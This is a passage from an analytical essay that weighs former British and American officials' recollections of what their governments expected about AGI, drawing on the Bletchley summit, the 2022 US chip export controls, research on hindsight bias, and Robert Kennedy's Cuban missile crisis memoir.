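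In *Snippets 10*, a March 2023 post, Cummings recalls arriving at No 10 in an OpenAI T-shirt, which he wore to make people think about politics and technology. In January 2020 he began building a data science team there, partly to help the prime minister's office deal with AI. He says Johnson sidelined the team and Liz Truss moved it out of the office on her first day as prime minister.

The T-shirt and the team reflect Cummings's own beliefs. He also writes that when AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was still a niche subject, he never heard politicians mention it. If that includes his time in government, he worked with Johnson for more than a year without hearing him raise it.

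James Phillips, one of the "weirdos and misfits" Cummings recruited, became a special adviser to the prime minister on science and technology. In *Mind games* (The Spectator, 28 October 2023), he wrote that his team at No 10 often talked to researchers at AI companies and grew more and more concerned. The researchers thought they were "much closer to creating superintelligent AIs than was being publicly discussed", and some were frightened of what they were building. His article is first-hand testimony about what his close colleagues feared and how private conversations with people in the labs had persuaded them.

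The dates Phillips gave are later than his tone suggests. He said the companies expected superintelligence "in the short-term", then cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expected some form of human-equivalent intelligence within the next decade, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected it by 2030 or 2031. Even Altman's date was more than six years away when the article appeared, and further away when Phillips was at No 10. Unless the researchers privately gave earlier dates than their bosses, his team was not hearing about near-term AGI by the five-year standard.

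Britain's National AI Strategy, published in 2021, ended with a section on the risk from AGI and said that the Office for AI, a government unit, should pay attention to it. That is a planning assumption at most, and it doesn't show that Boris Johnson or his ministers had a view on the risk.

### "They can't move"

The AI commentary in *Snippets 10* is mostly about Sunak's government, which Cummings was watching from outside. He wrote that people had been briefing Whitehall, including No 10, for months, and that "They can't move". He thought some officials understood the stakes but almost nobody in government had any idea what to do.

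He didn't predict when AGI would arrive. He called AGI a poorly defined term and suggested that experts might still be arguing about whether it had been achieved when an AI system vaporised their conference. He forecast that within three years, by March 2026, there could be models "orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT4".

Cummings said that very few people in power knew what was happening in the top three labs, and that the labs' leaders had mostly not told them what they really thought. But he also said that officials were receiving briefings about unreleased systems that would be extremely big news. Both could be true if researchers gave the briefings, as they had to Phillips's team, or if the information reached only a few specialists. Cummings named nobody, and he had been out of government for more than two years.

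Cummings thought Whitehall could act fast only if the prime minister made AI a top personal priority and provided new money. As a partial alternative, he suggested appointing someone who reported directly to the prime minister, as the government had done for Covid vaccines in 2020. He thought No 10 had botched its chance and probably wouldn't recover.

Within a few months the government had done much of what Cummings recommended. It set up a Foundation Model Taskforce to research AI safety, with an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes it as modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, with the same delegated authority. Cummings had at least underestimated Sunak. Because he left the failed forecast online, his post is a better guide to what an informed critic believed in March 2023 than a memoir would be.

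### How Sunak decided to hold a summit

In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. At least three people who worked in No 10 or for Sunak have explained why this happened, and other insiders have spoken anonymously.

Sunak gave his fullest account in May 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a Tools and Weapons conversation with Brad Smith of Microsoft. Sunak now advises Microsoft and one other AI company. He said that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to the cabinet room and told him that their technology was improving so quickly that it had begun to surprise them, and that it would bring new risks. As he remembers it, they said "your time in office is going to have to deal with them". He thought about this overnight and told his team the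 next day that world leaders needed a summit on AI.

The remark about Sunak's time in office is the closest the story comes to a timeline. An election was due by January 2025, so unless he won it, the lab heads were talking about roughly the next 20 months. But Sunak was recalling their forecast three years later, and it was a forecast about risks. It doesn't imply that any of the four men expected AGI by then.

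The reporter Billy Perrigo gave a different version in Time's *Ground zero for AI safety* (January 2025). According to two people with knowledge of the May 2023 meeting, it began with a polite discussion of economic opportunities. Then Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that AI was as dangerous as pandemics or nuclear war, and he invited them to the summit.

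If Sunak issued that invitation at the meeting, he can't have first thought of a summit that night. The dates in Time's version are also a problem, because the declaration that fits the description came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Perhaps the three men had already signed it and Sunak had heard about it, or the informants merged two conversations.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave his account in early 2024 in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. He attributed much of what Britain did in 2023 to Sunak's belief that there was only a "limited window of time to act" and that a small country could act faster than other AI powers. Phillips, by then a former adviser, gave his explanation a week before the summit.

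| Witness | Position in 2023 | Who took the lead | Reason for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, in Tools and Weapons | Prime minister | The lab heads gave the warning and he decided on the summit | Progress that surprised even the labs, and the risks it would bring |
| Two unnamed people, in Time | Unknown, but they knew about the meeting | Sunak, who raised the risks himself | A declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
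| Clifford, in ChinaTalk | Sunak's representative for the summit | Sunak | A short window, with very powerful models on the way |
| Phillips | Former adviser | The taskforce | Researchers who believed superintelligence was close and did not know how to control it |

Sunak, Phillips and the people who spoke to Time all link the decision to warnings from people at the AI companies. Clifford instead stressed how little time there was to act before more powerful models arrived. He and Sunak agree that the prime minister's personal commitment mattered. Sunak claims less foresight than the anonymous sources give him, because he says other people had to alert him to the danger. His account also portrays the labs more favorably, as responsible companies asking governments to pay attention.

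The meeting probably wasn't the only cause. *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 2023), a New Statesman article from 13 June, described the change as it happened. In March a white paper had proposed light regulation to attract AI firms. Then some scientists issued apocalyptic warnings, people panicked about ChatGPT, and the government began telling journalists that it would take a harder line. This account suggests that public alarm was pushing No 10 in the same direction as the lab heads were.

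The advisers' roles are harder to separate. The Oxford Martin School's biographical page *Henry de Zoete* states that de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI until July 2024, "led the UK's approach on AI", including the summit and the creation of the institute. Time's *Matt Clifford* (2024) credits Clifford with helping to design the taskforce in spring 2023 and leading the summit negotiations. These descriptions could both be accurate, since de Zoete could have run the policy from No 10 while Clifford negotiated, but neither shows who persuaded Sunak. Clifford told ChinaTalk that he worked on the summit for only ten weeks, plus a two-week handover, so he started that job well after the decision to hold it.

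### AGI or nearer dangers

Only Phillips names superintelligence as the reason for the summit, and he was no longer in government. Sunak told Smith that companies agreed to share models before release so that governments could test them for security risks, such as help with cyber attacks or biological and nuclear weapons. He insisted that the institute was a technical body, not a regulator, and he passed no new AI laws.

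Clifford made similar statements at the time. A few days before the summit, he wrote in PoliticsHome that countries needed to build public expertise in AI safety. He added that Britain's leadership in the field was attracting talent and investment, a motive unrelated to AGI. In his ChinaTalk interview, he brought up AGI when discussing whether the United Arab Emirates might one day finance a company trying to build it.

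The choice of Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce is better evidence that someone in No 10 took AGI seriously. Hogarth, an investor, had recently published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like" AI. *UK Foundation Model Task Force*, a forum post about his appointment, quotes his appeal for AI specialists to join him, in which he wrote that "The time is now". A government that thought AGI was science fiction could have chosen from many candidates whose views would have been less embarrassing. Still, his appointment is stronger evidence about the few people who chose him than about the cabinet, and even they may have thought AGI was decades away.

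Sunak recalled some resistance inside government, which he described as doubt that Britain could organise such a summit in six months. He quoted the comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, in which civil servants call an idea brave when they think it is foolish. Clifford said some people, even in Sunak's own party, disliked the decision to invite China. Neither man described a colleague who thought the risks were exaggerated. There may have been none, but an official who thought so might well have found it easier to object to the timetable when speaking to the prime minister.

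Sunak has since said he should have done more. According to *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), he wishes he had talked to the country more about the coming change and what it would mean for families and public services. He said a prime minister can push only a handful of personal priorities through the system, and that AI should be one of three. This is close to the condition Cummings set in March 2023, and Sunak's regret suggests he never fully met it.

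This admission is easier to believe than his story about the cabinet room, because it makes him look worse. Buchanan made a similar admission about how the Biden White House handled jobs. Both governments set up institutes to test models but left the public largely unprepared for losing work to machines. That would be a strange omission if either government had been confident that AGI would arrive within five years.

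### The Starmer government

Clifford also advised Keir Starmer, who replaced Sunak in July 2024, and wrote his government's AI action plan. TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) reports that he became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025 and was to leave at the end of July for family reasons. His earlier title had been about safety. In The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026), Clifford praised Starmer for going "all-in" on the plan and complained that running an AI data centre still cost more in Britain than anywhere else in Europe. Both comments are about carrying out policy and contain no forecast.

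The same article reports that Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, predicted AGI before the 2029 election, and it defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans in every area. The date is close to Buchanan's, but the definition is much more demanding. Kyle was still a minister, in another cabinet post, when the article appeared, so this is not a former official's account. The forecast is also paraphrased, and the definition may be the journalist's. Even so, it is more specific than anything Sullivan has committed himself to.

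Kyle's colleagues do not seem to have shared his sense of urgency. According to The Spectator, Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, and Lisa Nandy, another cabinet minister, grumbled in July 2025 about a session on AI at a cabinet away-day. An unnamed colleague said that Miliband found AI "extremely inconvenient and annoying for net zero". The government didn't give data centres priority for connections to the electricity grid, and Britain was on course to miss its target of six gigawatts of AI-ready capacity by 2030. Miliband's objection was about carbon emissions, so it doesn't show whether he doubted Kyle's forecast. But if the cabinet had believed AGI would arrive within its term, it would probably have settled the argument over electricity.

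The enthusiasts were mostly interested in productivity. Morgan McSweeney, then Starmer's chief of staff, told friends that by 2030 AI would make the least productive person more productive than the most productive person was at the time. He was picturing better tools for workers rather than machines that could replace them. De Zoete, who had left No 10 by then, told the magazine that the government had made real progress but needed to do more because British sovereignty depended on it. An unnamed former adviser called AI a "bright spot" in a government that was otherwise doing badly, and said it risked wasting its good start.

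Harry Law, a former Google DeepMind researcher quoted in the magazine, argued that a government expecting AGI this decade would treat it "like a national emergency". Critics of the Biden administration made the same argument. Its weakness is that governments often do little about dangers they believe in. Starmer's government did keep Sunak's institute and gave it more money, but an official could support that because of terrorism and cyber attacks, whatever he thought about AGI.

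The New Statesman (2026) conducted dozens of interviews with people who work or used to work in government, and describes an administration that believes AI software could solve all its problems. Ministers could believe this about software already on sale without expecting AGI.

### Other governments through British eyes

Officials in Paris, Ottawa, Canberra or Taipei are best placed to describe what their own colleagues expected. The British organisers of the summit can add only impressions from their travels, mainly of how much thought other governments had given to AI.

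Clifford told ChinaTalk in early 2024 that he was surprised to find Britain such an outlier. Apart from the United States and China, he said, relatively few countries had considered how AI would change their economies and societies. He thought Britain was different partly because Google DeepMind is based in London, which gave politicians access to Hassabis and his team. He was speaking about AI in general. A government that had barely considered AI probably had no view on AGI, although some of its officials may have had one.

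China was more receptive than he had expected. He and others from the summit team went to Beijing and found themselves "pushing on an open door". The presentation on risk at the Beijing Academy of AI covered AI systems that copy and improve themselves, as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and reminded him of a post on an effective altruism forum.

Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, wasn't surprised, because he thought the Chinese discussion came largely from the Western one. If so, the presentation shows that Chinese researchers had read the same papers, but it is weak evidence that they reached the same conclusions independently. Clifford didn't claim that China's leaders shared the researchers' fears. He suggested that Beijing was also willing to talk because China felt far behind in AI at the time. A few months later its confidence had recovered, and he doubted that a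 summit held in May 2024 would have got even the limited agreement that Bletchley did.

Sunak argued for inviting China on the grounds that its leaders ought to have the same worries as anyone else. This was his own reasoning, and he didn't report anything they had told him. He said he had discussed the invitation with Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken, and Sullivan, so at least three Americans could check that part of his account.

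He remembered Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as a supporter of the summit from the start. But he complained that the European Union's AI law was too long and far too heavy for a technology at such an early stage. A politician could support the summit and the law solely because of the harms AI was already causing, so neither shows whether or when the Commission expected AGI.

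## Hindsight bias and the case of the 2022 chip controls

Buchanan, Sullivan, Cummings and Phillips have all described things they thought or did before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They did so knowing that AI had since improved very quickly, and people who know how something turned out find it hard to recall how uncertain it once looked. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), gives the example of a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had a 60 per cent chance of becoming president. After Obama won, the voter might decide that his chances in August had been at least 80 per cent.

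The voter in this example isn't lying, and an official who makes the same mistake about AI may not be lying either. Hindsight bias is hard to detect in an interview because a sincere witness can be wrong about their own past opinions.

### How people rebuild an old judgement

When an interviewer asks how likely something seemed in 2021, a former official may remember the old judgement or may have to reconstruct it. According to *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?*, a study of political forecasts, knowing the outcome can interfere in either case. It can damage the memory of the original judgement or make it harder to retrieve. An official who has to reconstruct the judgement starts from what they know now and adjusts backwards, usually not far enough.

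Roese and Vohs add that learning a new fact strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the others less prominent. A former adviser might clearly remember a meeting in which somebody predicted that bigger models would be much better, but forget an equally long meeting about a technology that came to nothing.

Hindsight can produce three beliefs: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". The first is a memory of a prediction, so a record from the time can confirm or refute it. The second is about the world, and the third is about the speaker's foresight. An official can correctly remember making a prediction and still exaggerate how confident they were.

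Interviews and memoirs may increase hindsight bias, because a good story makes events seem to follow naturally from each other. Roese and Vohs report that the better the story, the greater the bias. They also think motives contribute, such as the wish to avoid blame, but the evidence for this is weaker. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded in *The hindsight bias* (1991) that the main cause is probably how people think rather than what they want. If so, accounts from former officials with nothing to gain also need checking.

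### Remembered forecasts of Nixon's visits

The best-known test of remembered forecasts used Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, a report that became a journal article in 1975, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip. These included Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme.

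The students didn't know that they would be tested on their memory. Once each trip was over, two weeks to several months after the original forecasts, the researchers asked them to recall the probabilities they had given. The researchers told students who couldn't remember a figure to give the one they would have given before the trip. After collecting these answers, the researchers asked the students which events they believed had happened.

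About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened. The bias was more common after a longer delay, affecting 67 per cent of those asked within about two weeks of their original forecast and 84 per cent of those asked three to six months later. However, the groups were small and this difference could just about be due to chance.

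For events that students believed had happened, the typical remembered probability followed a rough formula:

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

Both probabilities are percentages. Students remembered giving a probability of about 65 per cent to an event they had originally put at 30 per cent, and about 84 per cent to one they had put at 80. The probabilities of unlikely events changed most because they had more room to rise. The formula is only approximate, and some of the data points it is based on come from five or fewer answers.

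The result was much weaker for events that students thought had not happened. Only 57 per cent of students generally remembered giving these events lower probabilities than they actually had, which is close enough to half that it could be chance. Perhaps people notice an event more than its absence.

The experiment also included students who had made no forecasts before the trips and had to say afterward what they would have predicted. They showed much the same bias as the others. Writing down a forecast therefore doesn't seem to protect a person's memory of it, though it lets someone else correct that memory.

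Fischhoff and Beyth describe how someone who gave an event a 30 per cent chance, was unprepared for it, and now remembers having said 50 may conclude that they more or less knew it was coming and simply weren't ready. A former adviser like this would blame slow preparation when the forecast was also at fault. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence retells the Nixon experiment in its publications, so American intelligence officers have long had reason to know about the problem.

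### How large the distortion is

Hindsight bias is modest in most experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If people's answers follow a bell curve, this means the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 per cent of those who don't.

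Christensen-Szalanski and Willham had earlier combined 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. The two results are closer than they look, because a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size.

Both analyses found that general-knowledge questions produce an especially large effect. Guilbault and colleagues found a smaller one for real events and case histories, which are more like a former official's memories. They also found that attempts to reduce the bias had not made it smaller. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful, because asking people to think of other explanations for what happened has reduced the bias in some experiments.

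Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, found a much bigger distortion among experts. In 1988 he asked them how likely the Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power in the Soviet Union within five years. The country dissolved three years later. In 1992 and 1993 he asked the experts to recall their answers. On average, they remembered a figure 31 percentage points too high, according to his book *Superforecasting*, quoted in The Independent's *I thought Sunak would be PM. Here's what I got wrong* (2022). One expert who had said 20 per cent remembered saying 70.

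The 31-point figure comes from one question about one extraordinary event, so it is not a standard correction to apply to every official's memory. But like that event, ChatGPT and the systems that followed surprised many people, who have since heard the simple explanation that developers used far more computing power. Roese and Vohs report that a surprise can increase hindsight bias once people find an explanation that makes sense of it.

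In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of an earlier Tetlock book, Collins reports that Tetlock also found that "fox" experts, who draw on many ideas, were less prone to hindsight effects than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Officials who were convinced that computing power was the key to AI may have been somewhat like hedgehogs on that subject.

People's memories of their own confidence also change. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, a 2026 experiment, 399 people later tried to recall how confident they had been before a task. Their recalled confidence had shifted towards their actual performance by 0.36 standard deviations. A former official who claims to have had a "conviction" may therefore correctly remember holding an opinion but misremember how strongly they held it.

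### Which statements hindsight can affect

Hindsight bias can't affect a forecast about something that hasn't happened yet. Buchanan's March 2025 statement that AGI was quite likely during Trump's presidency may be wrong, or too dependent on what the labs told him, but he could not have adjusted it to fit an outcome he did not know. Hindsight bias could affect a statement made in 2025 about what he or his colleagues believed in 2021, because by then he knew how AI had developed over those four years.

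Memories of AGI timelines fall somewhere in between. In 2025 nobody knew when AGI would arrive, so officials had no final outcome to read back into their memories. But they knew about ChatGPT and its successors, and many had come to expect AGI sooner than before. An official who expected AGI in 2045 when they joined the government and in 2030 when they left might later remember having first said 2035. None of these experiments tested exactly that, but it would fit the way people recall an earlier view by starting from their present one and adjusting too little.

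If AGI arrives by 2029, people who gave it a small chance in 2021 may remember having expected it, which would make later interviews less useful. If it doesn't, the Nixon results suggest that memories will change less, because the students' memories were less distorted for things that had not happened. Interviews from before 2029 will be valuable in either case.

### What Buchanan remembers about 2021

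Buchanan's interview with ChinaTalk, recorded in late 2025, is a clear case of a former official looking back on beliefs that turned out well. Schneider asked him what had stood out about AI and policymaking since he joined the Biden administration. Buchanan said that many hypotheses he had brought to the White House in 2021 but "couldn't prove to anyone" had come true, especially that AI would be important for national security and that computing power would be central to developing it.

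This was a friendly way to start a conversation, but it was a poor test of memory because Schneider's listeners heard the outcomes first. He soon mentioned that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was now worth $5 trillion. Fischhoff and Beyth asked for the remembered forecasts before the outcomes because they thought the opposite order might strengthen hindsight bias.

Buchanan partly resisted the temptation to claim foresight. He said he would "love to say" that he knew where AI was heading when he began exploring it in 2014 and 2015, but that he had simply found it intriguing. He also said that the importance of computing power "wasn't proven in any meaningful way" in 2021. Hindsight bias normally removes this kind of uncertainty from memory, so his admitting it makes the rest of his account more believable.

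He was vaguer about when he became convinced. He first placed the change between 2018 and 2020, when the scaling laws became clear. Then he said the strongest technical evidence came in 2020, with a paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, followed in May by OpenAI's GPT-3. If that evidence convinced him, he had held the view for only about a year when he entered the White House. That doesn't make the view less reasonable, but it is more recent than "2018 to 2020" suggests.

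It is also hard to judge Buchanan's foresight from his successes alone. Schneider asked whether the early believers in AI had merely been lucky, since people are always calling something the next big thing. Buchanan explained how he had come to believe in AI but did not name any of his 2021 hypotheses that had failed. He later admitted to one mistaken expectation, that the Trump administration would do much better on energy than it had.

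Buchanan recalled that Jason Matheny had asked whether officials could find ten more opportunities like the chip controls. Buchanan said they did something similar in biology, but he knew of nothing else on the same scale. A list of the other technologies the group considered urgent in 2021 would help show whether it had good judgement about technology in general or was right about one large thing.

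### What the group wrote and did before ChatGPT

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a small group with shared convictions about computing power arrived at the White House in 2021. Besides himself, he named Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. They spent 2021 and 2022 getting the export controls into place.

There is good evidence that they already believed computing power was important. In summer 2020 Buchanan published "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong" in Foreign Affairs. Its subtitle, "Computing Power, Not Data, Is the Secret to Tech Dominance", matches his later description of the argument. Many people then thought the country with the most data would win, so Buchanan was making a claim that could have turned out to be wrong, more than two years before ChatGPT.

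*The New Fire*, the book he wrote with Andrew Imbrie, also came out before ChatGPT, in 2022. It treats computing power as one of three ingredients of AI, along with data and algorithms. This view is more balanced than the article's subtitle suggests, although someone can think all three are necessary and still think computing power is the best one to restrict.

Buchanan said that "many of us" had written about these ideas in 2019 and 2020. Khan, for example, co-wrote *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It explained why advanced AI depends on specialised chips. The report is better evidence of what Khan believed at the time than anything he, Chhabra, McGuire or Collins might say in an interview now, since all four know what happened afterwards. But it can't show how widely others in the government shared the idea.

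Sullivan's September 2022 speech is a record from someone much closer to the president. He said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain fundamental technologies, and gave advanced logic and memory chips as examples. The export controls followed on 7 October, less than two months before ChatGPT appeared.

| What Buchanan said in late 2025 | Evidence from the time | How far hindsight could distort his claim |
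|---|---|---|
| He already thought computing power was central to AI | His Foreign Affairs article of summer 2020 | Very little on the belief itself, more on how confident he felt |
| Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible in some technologies | Sullivan's speech of September 2022 | Very little |
| The case for the chip controls did not need AGI | The reasons the Commerce Department published in October 2022 | Little on the public case, more on private motives |
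| "My view was always maximalist" | Internal drafts and emails, which remain closed | A great deal |

The controls are stronger evidence than the article because the government had to accept serious drawbacks to impose them. Buchanan said they cut China off from an important technology and that Nvidia and other big companies were unhappy with them. A government is unlikely to do that for an idea nobody in authority believes. Since the rule came before ChatGPT's release, nobody can have invented the belief behind it after that.

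Some details of the rule show what the group failed to foresee. Buchanan said they should have adopted performance density, which is roughly how much computing a chip does for its size, as a measure in 2022 instead of 2023. They also waited too long to restrict high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips. They negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese instead of imposing a blanket ban on chip-making equipment. Schneider mentioned a chart showing that exports of this equipment to China doubled after the controls began.

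These admissions make Buchanan look slightly worse, which makes them somewhat more credible, but they are also partly hindsight. The fact that everyone can see the right measure now doesn't show that it was obvious in 2022. Roese and Vohs say that it is sensible to use later knowledge for present and future decisions, but a mistake to judge past decision-makers as though they already had it.

Later events can, however, properly change our view of how likely something always was. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn that holds an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws a ball and puts it back four times, getting two of each colour. The chance that the next ball will be blue is 50 per cent. If it is blue, the urn probably contains more blue balls than we had reason to think. Under a standard rule that treats all mixtures as equally likely at the start, the estimated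 chance of drawing a blue ball rises to four in seven, or about 57 per cent.

Buchanan said the scaling laws had held for five years. That is a good reason to think that computing power was always going to matter, but it doesn't show how sure he was of this in January 2021.

### Chip controls without AGI

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". The published reasons for the rule support him. The Commerce Department said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve military decisions, commit human rights abuses, and build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. It also mentioned autonomous military systems, but a drone can find its own target without anything close to AGI.

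Buchanan was even more emphatic about the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised chip factories in the United States. He called it a supply-chain policy, "not an AGI-focused policy at all", and credited Chhabra and Khan with much of the work on it. If he had been rewriting the past to fit his later forecast, he could easily have described both measures as preparations for AGI.

But a policy that makes sense without AGI may still have been adopted partly because of it. In March 2025 Buchanan had told Klein that the administration imposed the controls early to buy time before more powerful AI arrived. The two accounts are compatible, since some officials may have supported the controls because of nuclear weapons and code-breaking, others because of what they expected from AI, and some for all of these reasons.

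The published justification for the 2022 chip controls can't show which reasons mattered most. Officials who expected AGI by 2030 would still have cited weapons, because this argument would persuade lawyers and allies who thought AGI was fantasy, but so would officials with no opinion on AGI. Since the wording is about equally likely in either case, it should hardly change anyone's view of what the group thought about AGI.

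Buchanan's remarks about his superiors are more informative. He said Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" while most people were thinking about Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. In one meeting, someone told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but they were dealing with practice. He describes a few specialists with strong views and a national security adviser who listened and eventually backed them, which is well short of a government that shared their convictions.

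He also did not say in the interview that the group had expected AGI by any particular year, and he mentioned no article, speech or memo from 2021 or 2022 that gave a date. The conclusion that computing power would make AI much better is compatible with AGI in 2027, in 2060 or never.

Buchanan and his colleagues deserve credit for seeing that computing power would matter, and acting on it, before most of the world had noticed. That doesn't mean they also foresaw AGI within five years, though listeners may easily assume they did because the two ideas now appear together so often.

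### Questioning witnesses with the documents in front of them

Historians use a method called critical oral history for cases like this. They bring together participants in a decision and scholars who have studied it, and they question the participants with documents from the time in front of everyone. A participant who claims to have opposed a plan may have to explain a memo in which they supported it. The documents can also remind people of things they had forgotten.

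The American scholars James Blight and Janet Lang developed the method in the late 1980s for a series of conferences on the Cuban missile crisis. At a meeting in Havana in 1992, a Soviet general told American veterans of the crisis, including former defense secretary Robert McNamara, that Soviet forces in Cuba had possessed short-range nuclear weapons. Interviews with the Americans alone would not have revealed this, which is a good reason to invite people from more than one side.

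Besides the five people Buchanan named, a meeting on the chip controls should include Sullivan, the Commerce Department officials who had to enforce the rule, and anyone who argued against it. The person who made the remark about theory and practice would be particularly useful. Buchanan also named three senior intelligence officials who understood the technology: David Cohen of the CIA, and Avril Haines and Charles Luftig of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They might know whether any intelligence assessment from 2021 or 2022 discussed AGI.

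The organisers would want the staff papers from those two years, the departments' comments on drafts of the rule, and any planning papers for Sullivan's 2022 exercise on an AI arms race, which may have considered AGI. Most of these are White House records that nobody can request before January 2030, and by then some witnesses will have told their stories dozens of times.

An interviewer could begin part of this work now by asking each of the five, separately and in writing, what probability they would have given in January 2021 to AGI by 2030, and which other technologies they considered urgent at the time. The interviewer should ask before mentioning ChatGPT or Nvidia's share price, and before the five talk to each other, since former colleagues can easily settle on one version of events.

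Careful instructions might help a little. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022), people who had judged an event in hindsight gave lower probabilities when they judged it again with foresight instructions. Asking former officials how AI progress could have stalled after 2021 might also help, because it would make them consider other possible outcomes. But attempts to reduce the bias have a disappointing record, so documents are likely to help more than instructions.

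Documents can mislead as well. Officials write memos to persuade particular readers, and one who privately expected AGI by 2030 might have left that out of a paper for the Commerce Department to avoid sounding like a crank. A file that never mentions AGI would therefore be only moderate evidence that nobody was thinking about it. Personal emails, bets with friends and predictions on public forecasting sites would also help, because officials had less need to win over a sceptical department when making them.

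## Self-justification and later jobs

Hindsight distorts people's memories without their intending it, but former officials also have reasons to prefer one version of the past. Those reasons can shape an account even when it contains no lies, because an official can choose which meeting to describe, where to begin the story and which failures to leave out.

### Five motives

Former officials who want credit are tempted to say that officials saw AGI coming early. Buchanan told ChinaTalk he was proud that "we got some of the biggest actions done before the whole world woke up". But anyone who claims foresight can expect to be asked why the government hadn't done more, as Klein asked Buchanan.

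The wish to avoid blame pushes former officials to give a later expected date for AGI, because a later date explains why they did not do more. Buchanan told Klein he had been preparing for something that would arrive after his time in office. He told ChinaTalk that officials had only begun to consider how AI should reorganise the intelligence agencies because "the tech wasn't there in '23 and '24".

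Together these two motives favour a narrow range of dates for AGI, soon enough that early action looks wise and late enough that the remaining work fell to others. Buchanan's forecast of AGI during Trump's presidency falls within that range. That is a reason to treat the forecast with care, but it doesn't mean he shaped it to fit, since the heads of several labs gave similar dates and had no record in the Biden White House to defend.

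The purpose of a story can also change how a witness describes the same facts. When Buchanan explained to ChinaTalk why he was convinced about computing power in 2021, he cited OpenAI's GPT-3 as strong evidence. To show how fast AI had improved, he and Dean Ball wrote in a May 2026 opinion piece, the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), that AI systems at the start of Biden's presidency "could barely put together coherent paragraphs". GPT-3 was the leading system then. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader who saw only the second would wonder what had convinced anyone about computing power in 2021.

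Former officials who criticise their successors make the danger sound nearer and their own preparations sound better. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the intelligence agencies had lost some of the people who understood AI best. He also said the Trump administration had included tighter controls on chip-making equipment in its action plan but had not imposed them. He may well be right on both points, but former officials risk comparing what the new administration has done with what the old one intended to do.

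Someone who hopes to return to government has reason to be vague about dates and generous about former bosses. Buchanan expects AI to be an issue in the 2028 presidential race, and a Democrat who won it would need staff in January 2029. A failed AGI forecast could hurt an applicant, as could having told a podcast that the last Democratic president wasn't interested. Sullivan may have refused to give a date for this reason, but honest uncertainty would explain it equally well. Buchanan said that Sullivan, Biden and Bruce Reed, a senior White House aide, "gave us top cover at every turn". Praise like this tends to exaggerate what former bosses believed, and claims about their beliefs are already the hardest to check.

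How a former official's current job affects their account depends on the employer. A lab that raises money on the promise of AGI benefits when a former White House adviser says AGI is close. A company that sells office software may prefer that the adviser talk about productivity. Both would like a story in which AI companies gave governments candid warnings. Publishers also have an interest in what former officials say. Buchanan is writing a book about AI for general readers, who would probably find a White House that saw AGI coming more interesting than one preoccupied with Ukraine.

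### Robert Kennedy and the tapes

A memoir of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis shows how far a sincere-sounding account can depart from what happened. Robert Kennedy was attorney general during the crisis, and his brother John was president. Robert's account, *Thirteen Days*, came out in 1969, the year after he was assassinated. Few of its first readers knew that the president had secretly recorded many of the meetings it describes.

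In the book, Kennedy consistently opposes a surprise attack on Cuba. He recalls passing a note saying that he now knew how Japan's wartime leader Tojo had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012), Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, compared the book with the recordings and found that Robert Kennedy had been one of the most hawkish people in the room. On the first day of the crisis, Kennedy wondered aloud whether the United States could find a pretext for war, and mentioned the *Maine*, the American warship whose sinking at Havana had helped start the Spanish-American War in 1898.

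Two days later, Kennedy did raise a moral objection on tape. He supported a colleague who had argued against a surprise attack, and asked what kind of country America would be if it made one. His memoir includes this objection but omits his earlier position. By the time he drafted the memoir in 1967, he was a critic of the Vietnam War and a possible candidate for president, so this version was also more useful to him politically.

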